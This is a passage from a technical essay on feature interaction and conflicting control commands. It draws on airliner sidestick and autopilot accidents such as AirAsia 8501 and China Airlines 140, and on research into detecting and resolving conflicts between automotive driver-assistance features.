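An elevator, unlike a telephone call, can take any angle within its range, so designers can add two commands, average them or limit one. Aviation settled on rules of this kind without calling the problem feature interaction. *Priority logic* determines which pilot's commands a flight computer carries out. A *force disconnect* switches the autopilot off when a pilot pushes or pulls hard enough on the controls. *Mode confusion* occurs when the automation is in one mode, such as climbing away from a runway, and the crew think it is in another.

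In a 1999 report on classifying system failures, Ladkin says mode confusion became more prominent as digital equipment spread through cockpits. He also notes that the same failure can count as a faulty component or a faulty interaction, depending on how the investigator divides the system into parts. An investigator who treats the pilot as one of those parts will probably describe conflicting commands from pilot and autopilot as an interaction, while one who looks only at the pilot will call it pilot error.

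### Two sidesticks, one command

The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire controls. Instead of a control column, each pilot has a small sidestick near the cockpit wall, and no linkage joins the two. Normally only one pilot flies. If both move their sticks, the flight computers add the two inputs and cap the sum at the full deflection of a single stick. With nose-up counted as positive and full deflection as 100%, inputs $s_1$ and $s_2$ give the command

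$$c = \max\bigl(-100\%,\ \min(100\%,\ s_1 + s_2)\bigr).$$

Suppose one pilot pulls 60% nose-up to climb and the other pushes 40% nose-down to descend. The computers subtract one input from the other and command 20% nose-up, so the airplane gently raises its nose, which neither pilot asked for. Because neither can feel the other's stick, each may notice only that the airplane is responding weakly or the wrong way. On later aircraft, lights and a spoken "dual input" warn them.

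The military aviation site Fighter Sweep describes this rule as averaging, which would give 10%. In normal flight, averaging would halve every command from a pilot flying alone, because the other stick would be at zero, whereas addition leaves that pilot with full authority. When both pilots pull at once, the cap keeps them from commanding more than one of them could alone.

Each stick also has a takeover button, which replaces addition with a priority rule. While a pilot holds the button, the computers ignore the other stick, and if both pilots press, the last to press has priority. On an airline pilots' forum, sandlapper223 (2015) explained that the cut-out is immediate and that holding the button for 40 seconds latches it, so that it continues after the pilot lets go. The post corrected a misunderstanding that also appears in Fighter Sweep, that the button must stay down for 40 seconds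 before it deactivates the other stick.

Boeing kept the column, including on the 777 of 1995, its first fly-by-wire airliner. A mechanical link makes the two columns move together, but the design lets a pilot force them apart in case one jams. The pilots' forces still add together. If resistance grows in proportion to the columns' movement, a pull that would hold them at 60% nose-up and a push that would hold them at 40% nose-down leave both at 20% nose-up, the same figure as before.

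Unlike Airbus sidesticks, linked columns let each pilot feel the other's effort immediately. They also let a stronger pilot overpower a weaker one, for better or worse, whereas a full push on one sidestick can only cancel a full pull on the other.

### AirAsia 8501

On December 28, 2014, an Indonesia AirAsia A320 crashed into the Karimata Strait, killing all 162 people on board. DW's *AirAsia final report blames crew, computer fault* (2015) traces the trouble to a cracked solder joint in the system that limits the rudder's travel. The system had already failed 23 times, according to AVweb's *Air Asia Report*. Flying's *AirAsia QZ8501 Crash* reports that a crew member pulled a circuit breaker to reset the system, which the recommended procedures did not call for. Pulling the breaker disengaged the autopilot and changed the flight control logic, and nine seconds passed before either pilot flew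 manually.

The captain then ordered "pull down". The first officer pulled back, and the airplane climbed steeply and stalled. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2015) by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, includes a separate section on the sidestick inputs in its analysis. According to AVweb's summary of the findings, the captain failed to take over control, and the conflicting inputs made the recovery ineffective.

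According to Fighter Sweep, the first officer held his stick fully back while the captain pushed his slightly forward. If "slightly" meant 20%, the combined command was 100 − 20 = 80% nose-up. Recovering from a stall requires a nose-down command, but even a full push by the captain would only have brought the sum to zero. To command nose-down, he had to press the takeover button or get the first officer to let go.

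The first officer's pull caused the stall, and summing the two pilots' inputs hindered the recovery. Linked columns would have let the captain feel the first officer pulling, though the captain might still not have been able to overpower him. The recommendations AVweb mentions concern training in recovering from such upsets and clearer procedures for taking over control.

### Software that limits the pilot

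Envelope protection is software that keeps an airplane within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles of attack, bank angles and loads within which it can fly safely. On an A320 with everything working, a pilot who pulls the stick fully back gets the largest angle of attack the software allows, and the wing does not stall. This rule resolves conflicts between the pilot and the software by giving the pilot priority within the envelope and the software priority at its edge.

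In *The Design Principles of Flight Deck Automation*, Brennan and Li (2017) associate hard limits of this kind with Airbus, and soft limits, which a pilot can override, with Boeing. They cite Boeing's stated philosophy that the crew are responsible for operating the aircraft safely and that the automation is there to help them.

Hard limits are most useful when there is no time for careful flying. A crew who see a hillside ahead need the steepest climb the wing can give. A hard limit lets the pilot pull fully back at once, while a soft one leaves the pilot to judge by feel how far to pull, and pulling too far stalls the airplane near the ground.

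But the software depends on its sensors, and a false reading can put the limit in the wrong place. The pilot may then be unable to exceed it. Exceeding a limit may also be the lesser evil in some emergencies, such as when the pilot must overstress the airframe to avoid a collision. A soft limit leaves that decision to the pilot, who can see outside.

Airbus deals with some bad readings by withdrawing the protection, which leaves pilots without it when they cannot trust their instruments. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, corrupted airspeed data made the autopilot disengage, and the flight controls reverted to a backup logic without the normal stall protection. Brennan and Li write that the first officer's inputs then stalled the aircraft without the crew realizing it. Both pilots grew confused about who had control and made conflicting sidestick inputs. The angle of attack exceeded 40 degrees,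 and the airplane was falling at 10,000 feet per minute.

A Boeing 777 also lost a protection, on the approach of Asiana flight 214 to San Francisco in 2013. The automatic throttle, even when switched off, could normally keep the airplane from getting too slow. The pilot's changes to the autopilot and throttle settings put the system into an unusual mode that disabled this function, and the airplane hit a seawall short of the runway. American investigators found that the crew had relied too much on the system, and that neither Boeing's manuals nor the airline's explained it fully.

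Pilots' opinions partly follow the airplanes they fly. Brennan and Li cite a 1995 study in which only the Airbus pilots favored hard limits, and a 2009 study in which some pilots wanted a switch to give them full authority.

Brennan and Li's data come from incident reports that crews had filed with NASA. Among the 178 usable reports, the incident began with automation in 61 of the 89 Airbus cases and 45 of the 89 Boeing ones. The statistical association was very weak, and the sample doesn't measure how often such events happen per flight. They found no evidence that either philosophy had harmed crews. In the Air France and Asiana accidents, at least, the choice between hard and soft limits seems to have mattered less than whether the crew knew which protection was still working.

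### China Airlines 140

On April 26, 1994, China Airlines flew an Airbus A300-600R from Taipei to Nagoya. The aircraft belonged to an older generation, with control columns instead of sidesticks. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission reconstructed the flight from the data and voice recorders in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996). The commission found no failure or malfunction that contributed to the accident, and the computers that controlled the trim worked as designed.

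The first officer was flying the approach by hand when, at about 1,070 feet, he accidentally moved the go lever, which starts a go-around, in which the crew abandon the landing and climb away. The go lever sits just below the knob of the thrust lever, and pilots move it in the same direction as they pull the thrust lever to reduce thrust. The engines sped up and the airplane leveled off above its descent path. The captain told the first officer that he had triggered the lever and said "disengage it". The first officer pushed the column forward to get back down.

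Thirteen seconds after the lever moved, a pilot engaged both autopilots. The investigators could not establish which one, but thought the crew may have hoped the autopilots would return the airplane to its descent path. Go-around mode was still active, so the autopilots began commanding a climb. Their motors could not raise the elevator, because the linkage let a pilot who pushed hard enough overpower them. The autopilots could still move the stabilizer, and the automatic trim ran it nose-up to put the airplane on the climb path.

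The recorded angles show both surfaces moving steadily away from their earlier settings:

| Seconds after go lever | Event | Elevator, nose-down | Stabilizer, nose-up | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Go lever moved | 0.3° | 5.3° | 4.0° |
| 13 | Autopilots engaged | 3.5° | 5.3° | 5.3° |
| 26 | First officer still pushing | 6.0° | 9.5° | 1.8° |
| 32 | Stabilizer near its limit | 8.5° | 12.3° | 3.5° |
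| 44 | Autopilots switched off | 9.9° | 12.3° | 5.5° |
| 52 | Automatic thrust increase | 9.9° | 12.3° | 8.6° |
| 58 | Captain takes over | 14.1° | 12.3° | 10.6° |
| 66 | Captain adds thrust to go around | 14.1° | 12.3° | 21.5° |
| 80 | Stall warning | 11.7° | 8.1° | 52.2° |

At first the elevator and stabilizer roughly canceled each other. The first officer also reduced thrust, and for a while the airplane descended almost as he wanted, so its path gave little sign of the conflict. But the stabilizer had moved seven degrees in about 18 seconds. At the illustrative ratio assumed earlier, 2.5 degrees of elevator for each degree of stabilizer, he would have needed 17.5 degrees of elevator to counter it, and the elevator could move only 15 degrees nose-down.

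While the autopilots were on, the voice recorder three times picked up a sound that was probably the first officer's trim switch. The switch had no effect, because the design disabled it whenever an autopilot was engaged. The captain twice more pointed out that the airplane was in go-around mode. The crew apparently tried to select the landing mode, but on this airplane the landing mode button alone could not cancel a go-around. They had to choose other vertical and lateral modes first.

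After 31 seconds the first officer switched the autopilots off. This ended the conflicting commands, but the stabilizer stayed where the motor had left it. He told the captain, "Sir, I still cannot push it down."

When the angle of attack passed 11.5 degrees, a protection called alpha floor automatically raised the thrust to its maximum. This normally helps prevent a stall, but with the stabilizer almost fully nose-up, the extra thrust pitched the nose up further.

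The captain took over, pushed the column to its forward limit and reduced thrust. He then gave up the landing and added thrust to go around. He used the trim switch only intermittently, and the commission thought he did not know the stabilizer's position. The nose rose to more than 52 degrees, and the airplane stalled. It hit the ground 100 seconds after the go lever had moved. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

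### What a push on the column meant

On the A300-600R, the effect of a push on the column depended on the autopilot's mode:

- While the autopilot was capturing the descent beam for landing, a moderate push added to its commands, so the pilot could help it along.
- In most other modes, a force of more than 15 kilograms disconnected the autopilot.
- In go-around mode, and in the last 400 feet of an automatic landing, no amount of force disconnected it. The pilot could overpower the elevator, but the automatic trim kept working.

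This resembles the telephone hook switch that could mean four different things, but here a wrong guess moved the aircraft's stabilizer. The commission suggested that the crew may have wrongly generalized from the first case. The captain may also have drawn on his experience of the Boeing 747. The override in go-around mode was meant to protect pilots from a faulty autopilot. The manual included a warning that using it against a working autopilot could put the stabilizer dangerously out of position, but that warning helps only a pilot who already knows whether the autopilot is faulty.

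Three serious incidents, in 1985, 1989 and 1991, had already followed the same pattern. After the first, Airbus introduced the 15-kilogram disconnect, but not for go-around mode or the last part of an automatic landing, presumably so that an accidental push would not switch off the autopilot close to the ground. In June 1993 Airbus offered airlines a change that extended the disconnect to go-around mode above 400 feet.

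Airbus classed the change as "recommended", not "mandatory". China Airlines judged it not urgent and planned to modify each flight computer when it next needed repair, but none went for repair before the accident. The commission concluded that the modification would have prevented the conflict. The manual gave the force for overpowering the elevator nose-down as 20 kilograms, so a disconnect set at 15 kilograms would have acted before the pilot could overpower the autopilot.

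The crew also had no audible warning that the stabilizer was moving. Originally, a tone sounded when the stabilizer moved for some time, whether a pilot or the autopilot was moving it. British regulators found that the tone sounded too often during automatic landings and asked Airbus to make it less frequent. Airbus removed it whenever the autopilot was engaged. Two trim wheels beside the pilots still turned with the stabilizer, but the cockpit was dark and the crew were watching the runway and the instruments.

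The French accident investigators objected to parts of the report in comments printed with it. They argued that any pilot learns to switch off automation that behaves unexpectedly, and that the heavy force on the column was a warning. Grasping and turning a trim wheel would have disconnected the autopilot and corrected the stabilizer in one action, as the crew in the 1989 incident had shown. The first officer had also done a simulator exercise on fighting the autopilot in go-around mode. The French opposed adding another alarm because too many alarms are a hazard.

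They were right that the crew had a way out, but crews had now got into this conflict four times in nine years, which suggests that the rule was at fault as well as the training. The French investigators had themselves recommended the automatic disconnect in June 1994. France made the modification compulsory that August, giving operators 24 months to comply, and the FAA soon did the same, giving them 60 days.

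The new rule did not cover altitudes below 400 feet, where a pilot pushing against a go-around could still send the stabilizer nose-up. The French comments mention a further order to cover those altitudes, and American accident investigators asked for a disconnect that worked at any height and in any mode. Other designs stop the trim motor instead. The Boeing 737 did this with a cutoff switch under the column, which MCAS later bypassed.

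### Searching an autopilot for hidden conflicts

The conflict at Nagoya depended on a difference between what the autopilots were doing and what the crew thought the autopilots were doing. *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation* (Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, 2014) describes a way to look for such differences in a design before anyone flies it. A Petri net is a diagram of places, which can hold tokens, and transitions, which move tokens between places. A transition can occur only when every place that leads into it holds enough tokens.

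In their model one token marks the autopilot's actual mode and another marks the mode the pilot believes it is in. If the pilot presses a button to change from mode $S_1$ to mode $S_2$, both tokens move. If the autopilot makes the change by itself and the pilot doesn't notice, only the first token moves:

$$(S_1, S_1) \;\rightarrow\; (S_2, S_1).$$

Any transition that needs both tokens in $S_1$ is now dead, meaning it can no longer occur. An analyst can search the model for dead transitions without first listing every dangerous mismatch between mode and belief.

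Pizziol and colleagues designed an autopilot that borrowed its logic from several real ones. The search flagged three automatic changes, which the researchers then built into a 15-minute flight in a simulator:

1. Air traffic control orders the pilot to level off because of another aircraft 600 feet above. The airplane is within five knots of its maximum speed, so the autopilot raises the nose to slow it and climbs toward the traffic.
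2. A gust pushes the speed over the limit just before the airplane reaches 11,000 feet. The autopilot disconnects, but the overspeed alarm suppresses the disconnection alarm, and the airplane keeps climbing.
3. The airplane comes close to maximum speed in a descent. The autopilot would normally climb, but the pilot has selected a lower altitude, and the contradiction makes it level off instead.

Ten general aviation pilots took part, with between 55 and 12,000 hours of flying experience. Not all of them met every conflict, because one slowed down in time to avoid the first and another never flew fast enough to trigger the third. The results for individual pilots were as follows:

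| Conflict | Pilots who faced it | Noticed | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb instead of level flight | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Autopilot disconnects | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Level flight instead of descent | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The paper's summary gives slightly different figures, with eight pilots missing the first conflict and everyone noticing the third. By either count, pilots who noticed a conflict did not always identify its cause or respond quickly. In the third case, most pilots saw that something was wrong, but all except one thought the autopilot had failed. In the second, they only had to press one button, but took between 3 and 37 seconds to make their first useful move.

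These results are striking because the pilots knew the purpose of the experiment. The researchers had explained the autopilot's logic, made the pilots repeat it, and put them through the same kinds of situation during an hour of training. An airline crew who met one of these changes without warning might do worse, although they would have more experience with automation than most light-aircraft pilots.

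The experiment is weaker as a test of the Petri net. All the pilots met the conflicts in the same order. The first came during a busy climb and the second in a quiet moment when everyone was watching the altimeter, so workload may explain much of the difference between those two. The model did not rank the three conflicts. It also assumed that pilots would miss the red signal on the main display for the first change, so that part of the prediction was built in. The flight included no automatic changes that the model classed as harmless for comparison. Pizziol and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not find every conflict.

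A designer who finds a conflict this way can't always remove it. The autopilot has to disconnect at some point outside the flight envelope, because no control law can fly the airplane there. The researchers suggest training and better messages for such cases. In the third conflict, for example, the display could tell the pilot that the airplane has leveled off because its speed is too high and the selected vertical speed is inconsistent.

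## Cars, 2000s to 2018: from missed combinations to conflicts over brakes and throttle

An airliner's manufacturer decides how the pilots and the automatic systems share the controls. A carmaker has less say because separate suppliers write much of the software. *Detection of Feature Interactions in Automotive Active Safety Features* (Juarez Dominguez, 2012), a University of Waterloo doctoral thesis, cites estimates that a premium car of the time had 70 to 100 networked computers and that carmakers created only about a quarter of a car's value. Suppliers often give the carmaker only an external description of their software, yet all the features that move the car must share the same throttle, brakes and steering.

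### When designers expect the conflict

An engineer who adds automatic emergency braking to a car with cruise control knows in advance that the two will sometimes conflict, because one slows the car and the other maintains its speed, whereas a telephone company could be surprised that call forwarding defeated call screening. The engineer still has to work out what the car should do when the conflict occurs.

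Bergstra and Burgess (2020) write in an endnote to *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm* that the original work on feature interaction concentrated on unforeseen and unintended phenomena, the "oversights of designers", while more recent work concentrates on "the handling of conflicting actuator inputs". For the newer meaning they cite only a 2018 paper on testing self-driving cars, which makes the change look later than it was. The emphasis moved gradually, and neither meaning replaced the other. Juarez-Dominguez, Day and Joyce (2008), in *Modelling Feature Interactions in the Automotive Domain*, had already defined the problem in cars as requests to actuators that cause contradictory physical forces, and telephone engineers had long ranked features that they knew would compete for a busy line.

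A survey from the same year takes a position between the two. Nhlabatsi, Laney and Nuseibeh (2008), in *Feature interaction: the security threat from within software systems*, say that the problem usually appears as conflicting actions on a shared context. They write each feature's promise together with its surroundings:

$$S_1, W_1 \models R_1, \qquad S_2, W_2 \models R_2.$$

Here $S$ is the feature's specification, $W$ the part of the world it works on, and $R$ its requirement. The features can disturb each other where $W_1$ and $W_2$ overlap. In one of their examples, a home security system that films burglars and an entertainment system that records television share a disc recorder. Giving each system its own recorder would remove the conflict. A carmaker can't solve a conflict over speed that way, because the car has only one speed however many actuators it has.

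The survey's example from cars shows that ranking features can settle a conflict but leave a security problem. An alarm system keeps the doors locked, and a crash system unlocks them after an impact on the front bumper to let people out. If safety outranks security, as the survey assumes, a thief can open a car waiting at an intersection by hitting its bumper with a hammer. The ranking is sensible, but the crash system still has to distinguish a collision from a hammer blow. Atlee (2011), in *Feature Interactions*, a conference talk, gives a more reassuring account of a similar case. When a thief kicks a parked car, nothing happens in practice, because developers have resolved that interaction, like most others, before the car goes on sale.

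Feature interactions are easier to analyze in cars than they were in telephone networks. Juarez-Dominguez and colleagues point out that the manufacturer fixes the set of features by the time of sale, that a car runs only one copy of each, and that designers know every actuator and its range of values. They put the number of actuators at 10 to 20. Analysts can therefore examine the designs in advance, whereas a telephone subscriber might add a feature at any time.

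Engineers could still overlook a conflict. During visits to General Motors, Juarez Dominguez watched experts meet to list the situations in which they thought features would interact unsafely, but nothing guaranteed that the list was complete. The industry's usual failure analysis didn't help much either, because it covers what happens when one feature breaks, and in these conflicts every feature is working.

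Designers can also foresee a conflict but overlook situations in which their rule for resolving it fails. In an example from the thesis, collision avoidance commands hard braking while another feature, which pulls the car over to let an ambulance pass, commands soft braking. An engineer might therefore rank collision avoidance first. But when collision avoidance commands soft braking and the other feature commands medium braking, that ranking gives the car less braking than the other feature commanded. Taking the harder of the two commands would handle both situations, but an engineer who had considered only one of them would have no reason to prefer that rule.

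### Commands that have a size and a time

Brake commands, like elevator commands, vary in magnitude. If one feature commands 30 percent of full braking and another commands 32 percent, the difference hardly matters, but a difference between 30 and 80 percent is serious. Any definition of a conflict between brake commands therefore needs a threshold for how much they differ.

Commands issued at different times can also conflict, because a car takes a moment to respond. Atlee describes cruise control accelerating and collision avoidance braking a fraction of a second later, and asks how short the interval must be for the two actions to count as a conflict. The throttle may still be opening when the brakes come on.

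Juarez Dominguez's definition covers both points. It also covers commands to different actuators that affect the same physical quantity, such as speed. Let $x$ and $y$ be commands to two such actuators, $v$ a threshold that experts choose, and $\tau$ a time limit. A conflict exists when one of these conditions holds:

| | Commands in the same step | Commands at different times, less than $\tau$ apart |
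|---|---|---|
| One actuator | $\lvert x_1 - x_2 \rvert > v$ | $\lvert x_{\text{now}} - x_{\text{last}} \rvert > v$ |
| Two actuators | $x > v_x$ and $y > v_y$ | $x_{\text{now}} > v_x$ and $y_{\text{last}} > v_y$ |

Two commands to the same actuator conflict when they differ by more than a set threshold. If the brake threshold is 30 percentage points, commands for 80 and 40 percent braking conflict, but commands for 80 and 60 percent do not. Commands to two different actuators conflict only when both are large. A little throttle with a little braking may be harmless, but strong throttle with strong braking makes the engine and the brakes work against each other. The throttle can also conflict with the steering, since accelerating through a sharp turn may roll the car over.

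The thresholds are difficult to choose because a difference that is safe on a dry road at 30 km/h may be dangerous on a wet road at 100 km/h. Juarez Dominguez used fixed values and suggested that later work should vary them with conditions. She lists how to choose values that miss no dangerous conflict as an unsolved problem.

Features can also affect each other through the car's motion, without sending large commands at the same time. When one slows the car, the others read the lower speed from their sensors and respond to it. The features exchange no messages, and their suppliers may not know about each other's features.

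### The brakes of the 2010 Prius

The 2010 Toyota Prius, a hybrid, had both conventional hydraulic brakes and regenerative brakes, which turned the car's motion into electricity and stored it in the battery. A third feature, the anti-lock braking system (ABS), kept the car stable and steerable when the wheels lost grip.

In ordinary driving the hydraulic and regenerative brakes worked together. According to the statement that Toyota (2010) issued with its recall, the car could switch at low speed to hydraulic braking alone so that ABS could operate, and the driver might then get less braking and need more distance to stop. A simplified sum shows how this can happen. The total braking force is

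$$B = H + R,$$

where $H$ comes from the hydraulic brakes and $R$ from the regenerative ones. If the driver's foot is producing 60 units of $H$ and 40 of $R$, and the car drops $R$ to zero, then $H$ has to rise to 100 at once. If it stays at 60, the car loses two fifths of its braking although the driver's foot hasn't moved. (The figures are invented.)

Drivers complained that the brakes briefly released when the car crossed a pothole or a bump. A copy of the recall record, *Abs ecu programming*, describes the same effect during slow and steady braking on rough or slick roads. The closing record from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, covers 133,459 cars and 1,427 complaints. The complaints included 62 reports of crashes or fires and 12 injuries, but no deaths. The reports came from owners and Toyota's files, so the record doesn't establish that the brakes caused each crash.

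Consumer Reports' *Toyota recalls 2010 Prius, Lexus HS 250 hybrids* (2010) quotes the regulator, NHTSA, describing the fault as a "momentary loss of braking capability". Toyota said that pressing the pedal harder would still produce the intended braking, and that it was recalling the cars to maintain customers' confidence. Both descriptions may be accurate, but a driver needs time to notice the change and press harder. A car at 30 km/h travels about four meters in half a second, which can be the distance to the car in front. Toyota's remedy was new ABS software for the Prius and about 14,500 Lexus hybrids.

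The case doesn't fit neatly into either meaning of feature interaction. Toyota's engineers had considered the combination, since they programmed the car to switch between the two kinds of braking. The features' purposes didn't conflict either, because all of them were helping the driver stop. Atlee treats it as a planned interaction that went wrong because complex controllers are prone to error. A search for contradictory commands would probably have missed the fault, which lay in the total braking force during the handover. An engineer could find it only by comparing that total with the force the driver requested.

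### Cruise control on a slippery road

Atlee's talk describes another case from NHTSA's material, an interaction between cruise control and traction control, but doesn't name the model or the recall. Traction control prevents the wheels from slipping by adjusting the engine's output and the brake pressure. When the wheels slipped on a rough or slippery road, engine power increased to maintain the set speed. The driver felt a sudden acceleration, and the car became difficult to control.

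The talk doesn't trace the individual commands, but a likely sequence starts when traction control cuts the power or brakes a slipping wheel, which slows the car. When the speed drops below its target, cruise control commands more power, making the wheels more likely to slip again. Once they regain their grip, the extra power pushes the car forward. Each feature reacts correctly to a change the other caused.

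The resolution was to advise drivers not to use cruise control on slippery roads. This leaves the driver to prevent the conflict, which works only if the driver recognizes a slippery patch before the wheels reach it. Software could instead switch cruise control off whenever traction control acts, without relying on the driver's foresight. But the two features would have to exchange a message, and their suppliers may not have provided for one.

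A fault in one feature can also spread to others. On the 2003 Toyota Sequoia, the skid control software miscalculated the steering angle at low speed. It therefore found too large a difference between the driver's intended direction and the car's actual direction, and activated traction or stability control when nothing was wrong. Drivers lost control of the throttle, and one or more brakes could engage without turning on the brake lights, so drivers behind had no warning. Atlee reports no crashes but several near misses, some with following traffic and some with oncoming traffic as the car turned across its path.

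### Testing seven features against one another

Juarez Dominguez wanted to find every conflict in a set of features before anyone chose a resolution rule. No public models of such features existed, so she wrote seven, with help from a mechatronics engineer, and based some of them on descriptions that the supplier TRW Automotive had published. They control the following actuators:

- Cruise control uses the throttle.
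- Collision avoidance brakes for obstacles ahead, and reversing assistance for obstacles behind.
- Lane guide steers the car back into its lane.
- Emergency-vehicle avoidance pulls the car over, using throttle, brakes and steering.
- Park assist (for parallel parking) and parking-space centering (for perpendicular parking) also use all three.

She drew each feature in Stateflow, a tool that car and aircraft engineers use to design control software as diagrams of states and transitions. Cruise control, for instance, has states for coasting and accelerating, and switches to accelerating when the car is below its target speed and the vehicle ahead is more than 50 meters away.

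Her translator then converted the diagrams into the input language of SMV, a model checker. The order of events was the hard part, because Stateflow runs the parallel parts of one feature in turn, all on the same sensor readings, while separate features in a car run simultaneously. The translated model therefore holds the readings constant until every part of both features has run, and a feature that finishes early keeps its command unchanged until then. SMV compares the commands only at the end of such a round, because otherwise it might compare one feature's new command with the other's old one.

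The model left out the physics of the car. Speed, distance and the other readings could take any permitted value in each round, whatever the features had just commanded. This simplified the search and covered any motion the car might make, but it also included impossible ones. For example, an imminent collision could become a mild threat in the next step, and an engineer would have to decide whether that could really happen.

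A model checker normally stops at the first violation and reports the steps that led to it. Juarez Dominguez's program, Alfie, made it continue. Alfie took the reported steps, removed repeated loops and differences in data values, and kept the remaining path through the two diagrams as $c_1$. It then ran the checker again with a weaker requirement:

$$\text{(no conflict ever occurs)} \;\lor\; c_1.$$

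Because the requirement now allowed the known path, SMV returned a different one, $c_2$, which Alfie added in the same way. This repeated until SMV found no new path. Alfie could also group conflicts more coarsely, by the states in which they occurred or by the last transitions before them.

Each excused path made the requirement longer and harder to check. If a run lasted more than an hour, Alfie split the job into one part for paths through a particular state or transition and another for the remaining paths. It doubled the time limit with each further split.

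### What the search found and what it cost

Seven features form 21 pairs, and a pair can meet at more than one actuator. Juarez Dominguez ran 22 checks for conflicts over one actuator and 27 for conflicts between two. Four checks of each kind found a conflict:

| Features | Conflicting commands | Distinct paths | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane guide and emergency-vehicle avoidance | Steer left, steer right | 9 | 5 minutes |
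| Parking-space centering and emergency-vehicle avoidance | Steer left, steer right | 3 | 22 seconds |
| Cruise control and emergency-vehicle avoidance | Different throttle settings | 3 | 81 minutes |
| Collision avoidance and emergency-vehicle avoidance | Hard and soft braking | At least 44 | 158 hours |
| Cruise control and emergency-vehicle avoidance | Throttle, brakes | 4 | 34 minutes |
| Cruise control and lane guide | Throttle, steering | 3 | 11 minutes |
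| Cruise control and collision avoidance | Throttle, brakes | At least 15 | 231 hours |
| Emergency-vehicle avoidance and collision avoidance | Throttle, brakes | At least 33 | 281 hours |

Emergency-vehicle avoidance appears in six of the eight rows, which is unsurprising because it uses every actuator and can activate at any time. The two parking features also use every actuator but account for only one row. A simpler method that flagged every pair of features able to influence the same thing would have reported all 49 cases, 41 of them false alarms by the thesis's definition.

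Cruise control and collision avoidance conflict for a reason that telephone engineers would have recognized. Cruise control was designed on the assumption that only the driver brakes, which was true until other features could brake too. In the model, cruise control stops when the driver presses the brake pedal. Collision avoidance applies the brakes without moving the pedal, so cruise control can keep commanding throttle during an emergency stop.

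The three incomplete searches took about 28 days of computing in total on a server with 32 gigabytes of memory, and in each, SMV ran out of memory on some parts of the job. The number of ways two features could conflict mattered more than the size of the model, because each way lengthened the requirement. The search on lane guide and emergency-vehicle avoidance finished in five minutes, even though together they had 4.4 trillion reachable states. Collision avoidance and emergency-vehicle avoidance had only 2.6 billion, but they could conflict in many different ways. Splitting the job let Alfie find 44 paths in its search for braking conflicts between those two features, compared with 20 before the unsplit search ran out of memory.

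For all eight conflicts, Alfie listed the states in which they occurred, and the last transitions before them, in nine minutes or less. These shorter lists may often be enough for choosing a resolution rule, because the rule acts on the commands that arrive. The full paths are more useful to someone who wants to redesign the features.

Juarez Dominguez tests only pairs of features in her thesis. She argues that this is sufficient because no feature's output directly switches on another feature, as can happen in a telephone network. Her search also leaves the sensor readings unconstrained, which supports her argument because it already covers any effect a third feature might have on the car's speed.

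The other gaps matter more. She defined conflicts between commands at different times but left the search for them to future work, so the tests did not cover Atlee's example of braking just after acceleration. Removing loops from the paths could hide some distinct faults. One condition counts strong throttle as conflicting with steering only when the steering command is above 0, but the models use 1 for left and −1 for right. A car that accelerated hard while another feature steered it to the right would therefore pass the check.

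### Ruling out combinations before the search

When a detailed search of two features can take more than a week, engineers want to know which combinations they can skip. In *Morse* (2018), Millet, Day and Joyce proposed a tool that identifies these from facts that experts already know about the features. Experts write short statements such as "CA influences the brakes when speed > 25 and gear = drive", where CA is collision avoidance. They also list physical effects, such as the brakes' influence on speed. The tool needs no model of how a feature behaves internally.

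The tool turns these statements into a diagram of influences and follows the arrows. Two features can interact only if both influence the same thing and the conditions for both can be true together. In an example with four features from the Waterloo set, reversing assistance works only in reverse gear and the other three only in drive, so it drops out. Cruise control influences the throttle only at 40 km/h or more. That leaves two groups to examine:

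- Between 25 and 40 km/h, emergency-vehicle avoidance and collision avoidance can both affect the speed.
- From 40 km/h upward, with cruise control enabled, all three can.

Millet and colleagues state that at most one feature influences the speed in every other situation. However, emergency-vehicle avoidance and collision avoidance are both still active when the car is travelling at 40 km/h or more with cruise control off. This error doesn't affect the savings, because those two features already form a group.

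If each feature has $n$ possible states, checking all four together means examining up to $n^4$ combinations of states. The two groups need only

$$n^3 + n^2.$$

With 1,000 states per feature, the total falls from a trillion to about a billion. The conditions reduce the work further, since the analyst can ignore what a feature does at other speeds or in other gears. Unlike the thesis, this method doesn't assume that checking pairs of features is enough. But it doesn't find conflicts itself, so an engineer still has to search the remaining groups.

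The deductions hold only if the experts have listed every influence. Millet and colleagues acknowledge this and ask engineers to keep checking the statements as the design develops. If an influence is missing, the search leaves out a combination altogether. The four-feature example includes statements that the throttle and the brakes influence the speed, but none that the speed influences cruise control, although cruise control depends on the speed reading and probably responded to it on the slippery road. Two commands whose conditions can't be true at the same instant may also conflict if they are issued a moment apart. Atlee raises this kind of conflict in a question about timing.

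## Fixed rules for combining commands, 2008 to 2020

Juarez Dominguez found eight conflicts among seven features, and someone still has to decide what the car should do in each. Deciding case by case is slow, and the work starts again whenever the carmaker adds a feature. Engineers can instead choose a rule in advance and apply it to whatever commands arrive. Most such rules need only a line or two of arithmetic, so engineers can easily work out by hand what each one guarantees and where it fails.

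### Three target speeds

Suppose a driver has set cruise control to 110 km/h on a road with a limit of 100, and the car comes up 50 meters behind a van doing 85. Three features each send a target speed:

- Cruise control commands 110 km/h. It is required to hold the speed the driver set.
- A speed limiter commands 100 km/h. It is required to keep the car at or below the limit.
- Headway control, which keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, commands 85 km/h. It is required to keep the gap at 50 meters or more.

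No speed meets all three requirements, so every rule breaks at least one:

| Rule | Speed (km/h) | Driver's speed | Speed limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority to cruise control | 110 | Met | Broken | Broken |
| Priority to the limiter | 100 | Broken | Met | Broken |
| Priority to headway control | 85 | Broken | Met | Met |
| Latest command wins | 110, 100 or 85 | Varies | Varies | Varies |
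| Maximum | 110 | Met | Broken | Broken |
| Minimum | 85 | Broken | Met | Met |
| Average | 98.3 | Broken | Met | Broken |
| Cruise control switched off | 100 or 85 | Broken | Met | Varies |

At 110 km/h the car hits the van after about 7 seconds, and at 98.3 km/h it hits the van after about 13. Adding the commands together, as Airbus does with sidestick inputs, would give a target speed of 295 km/h.

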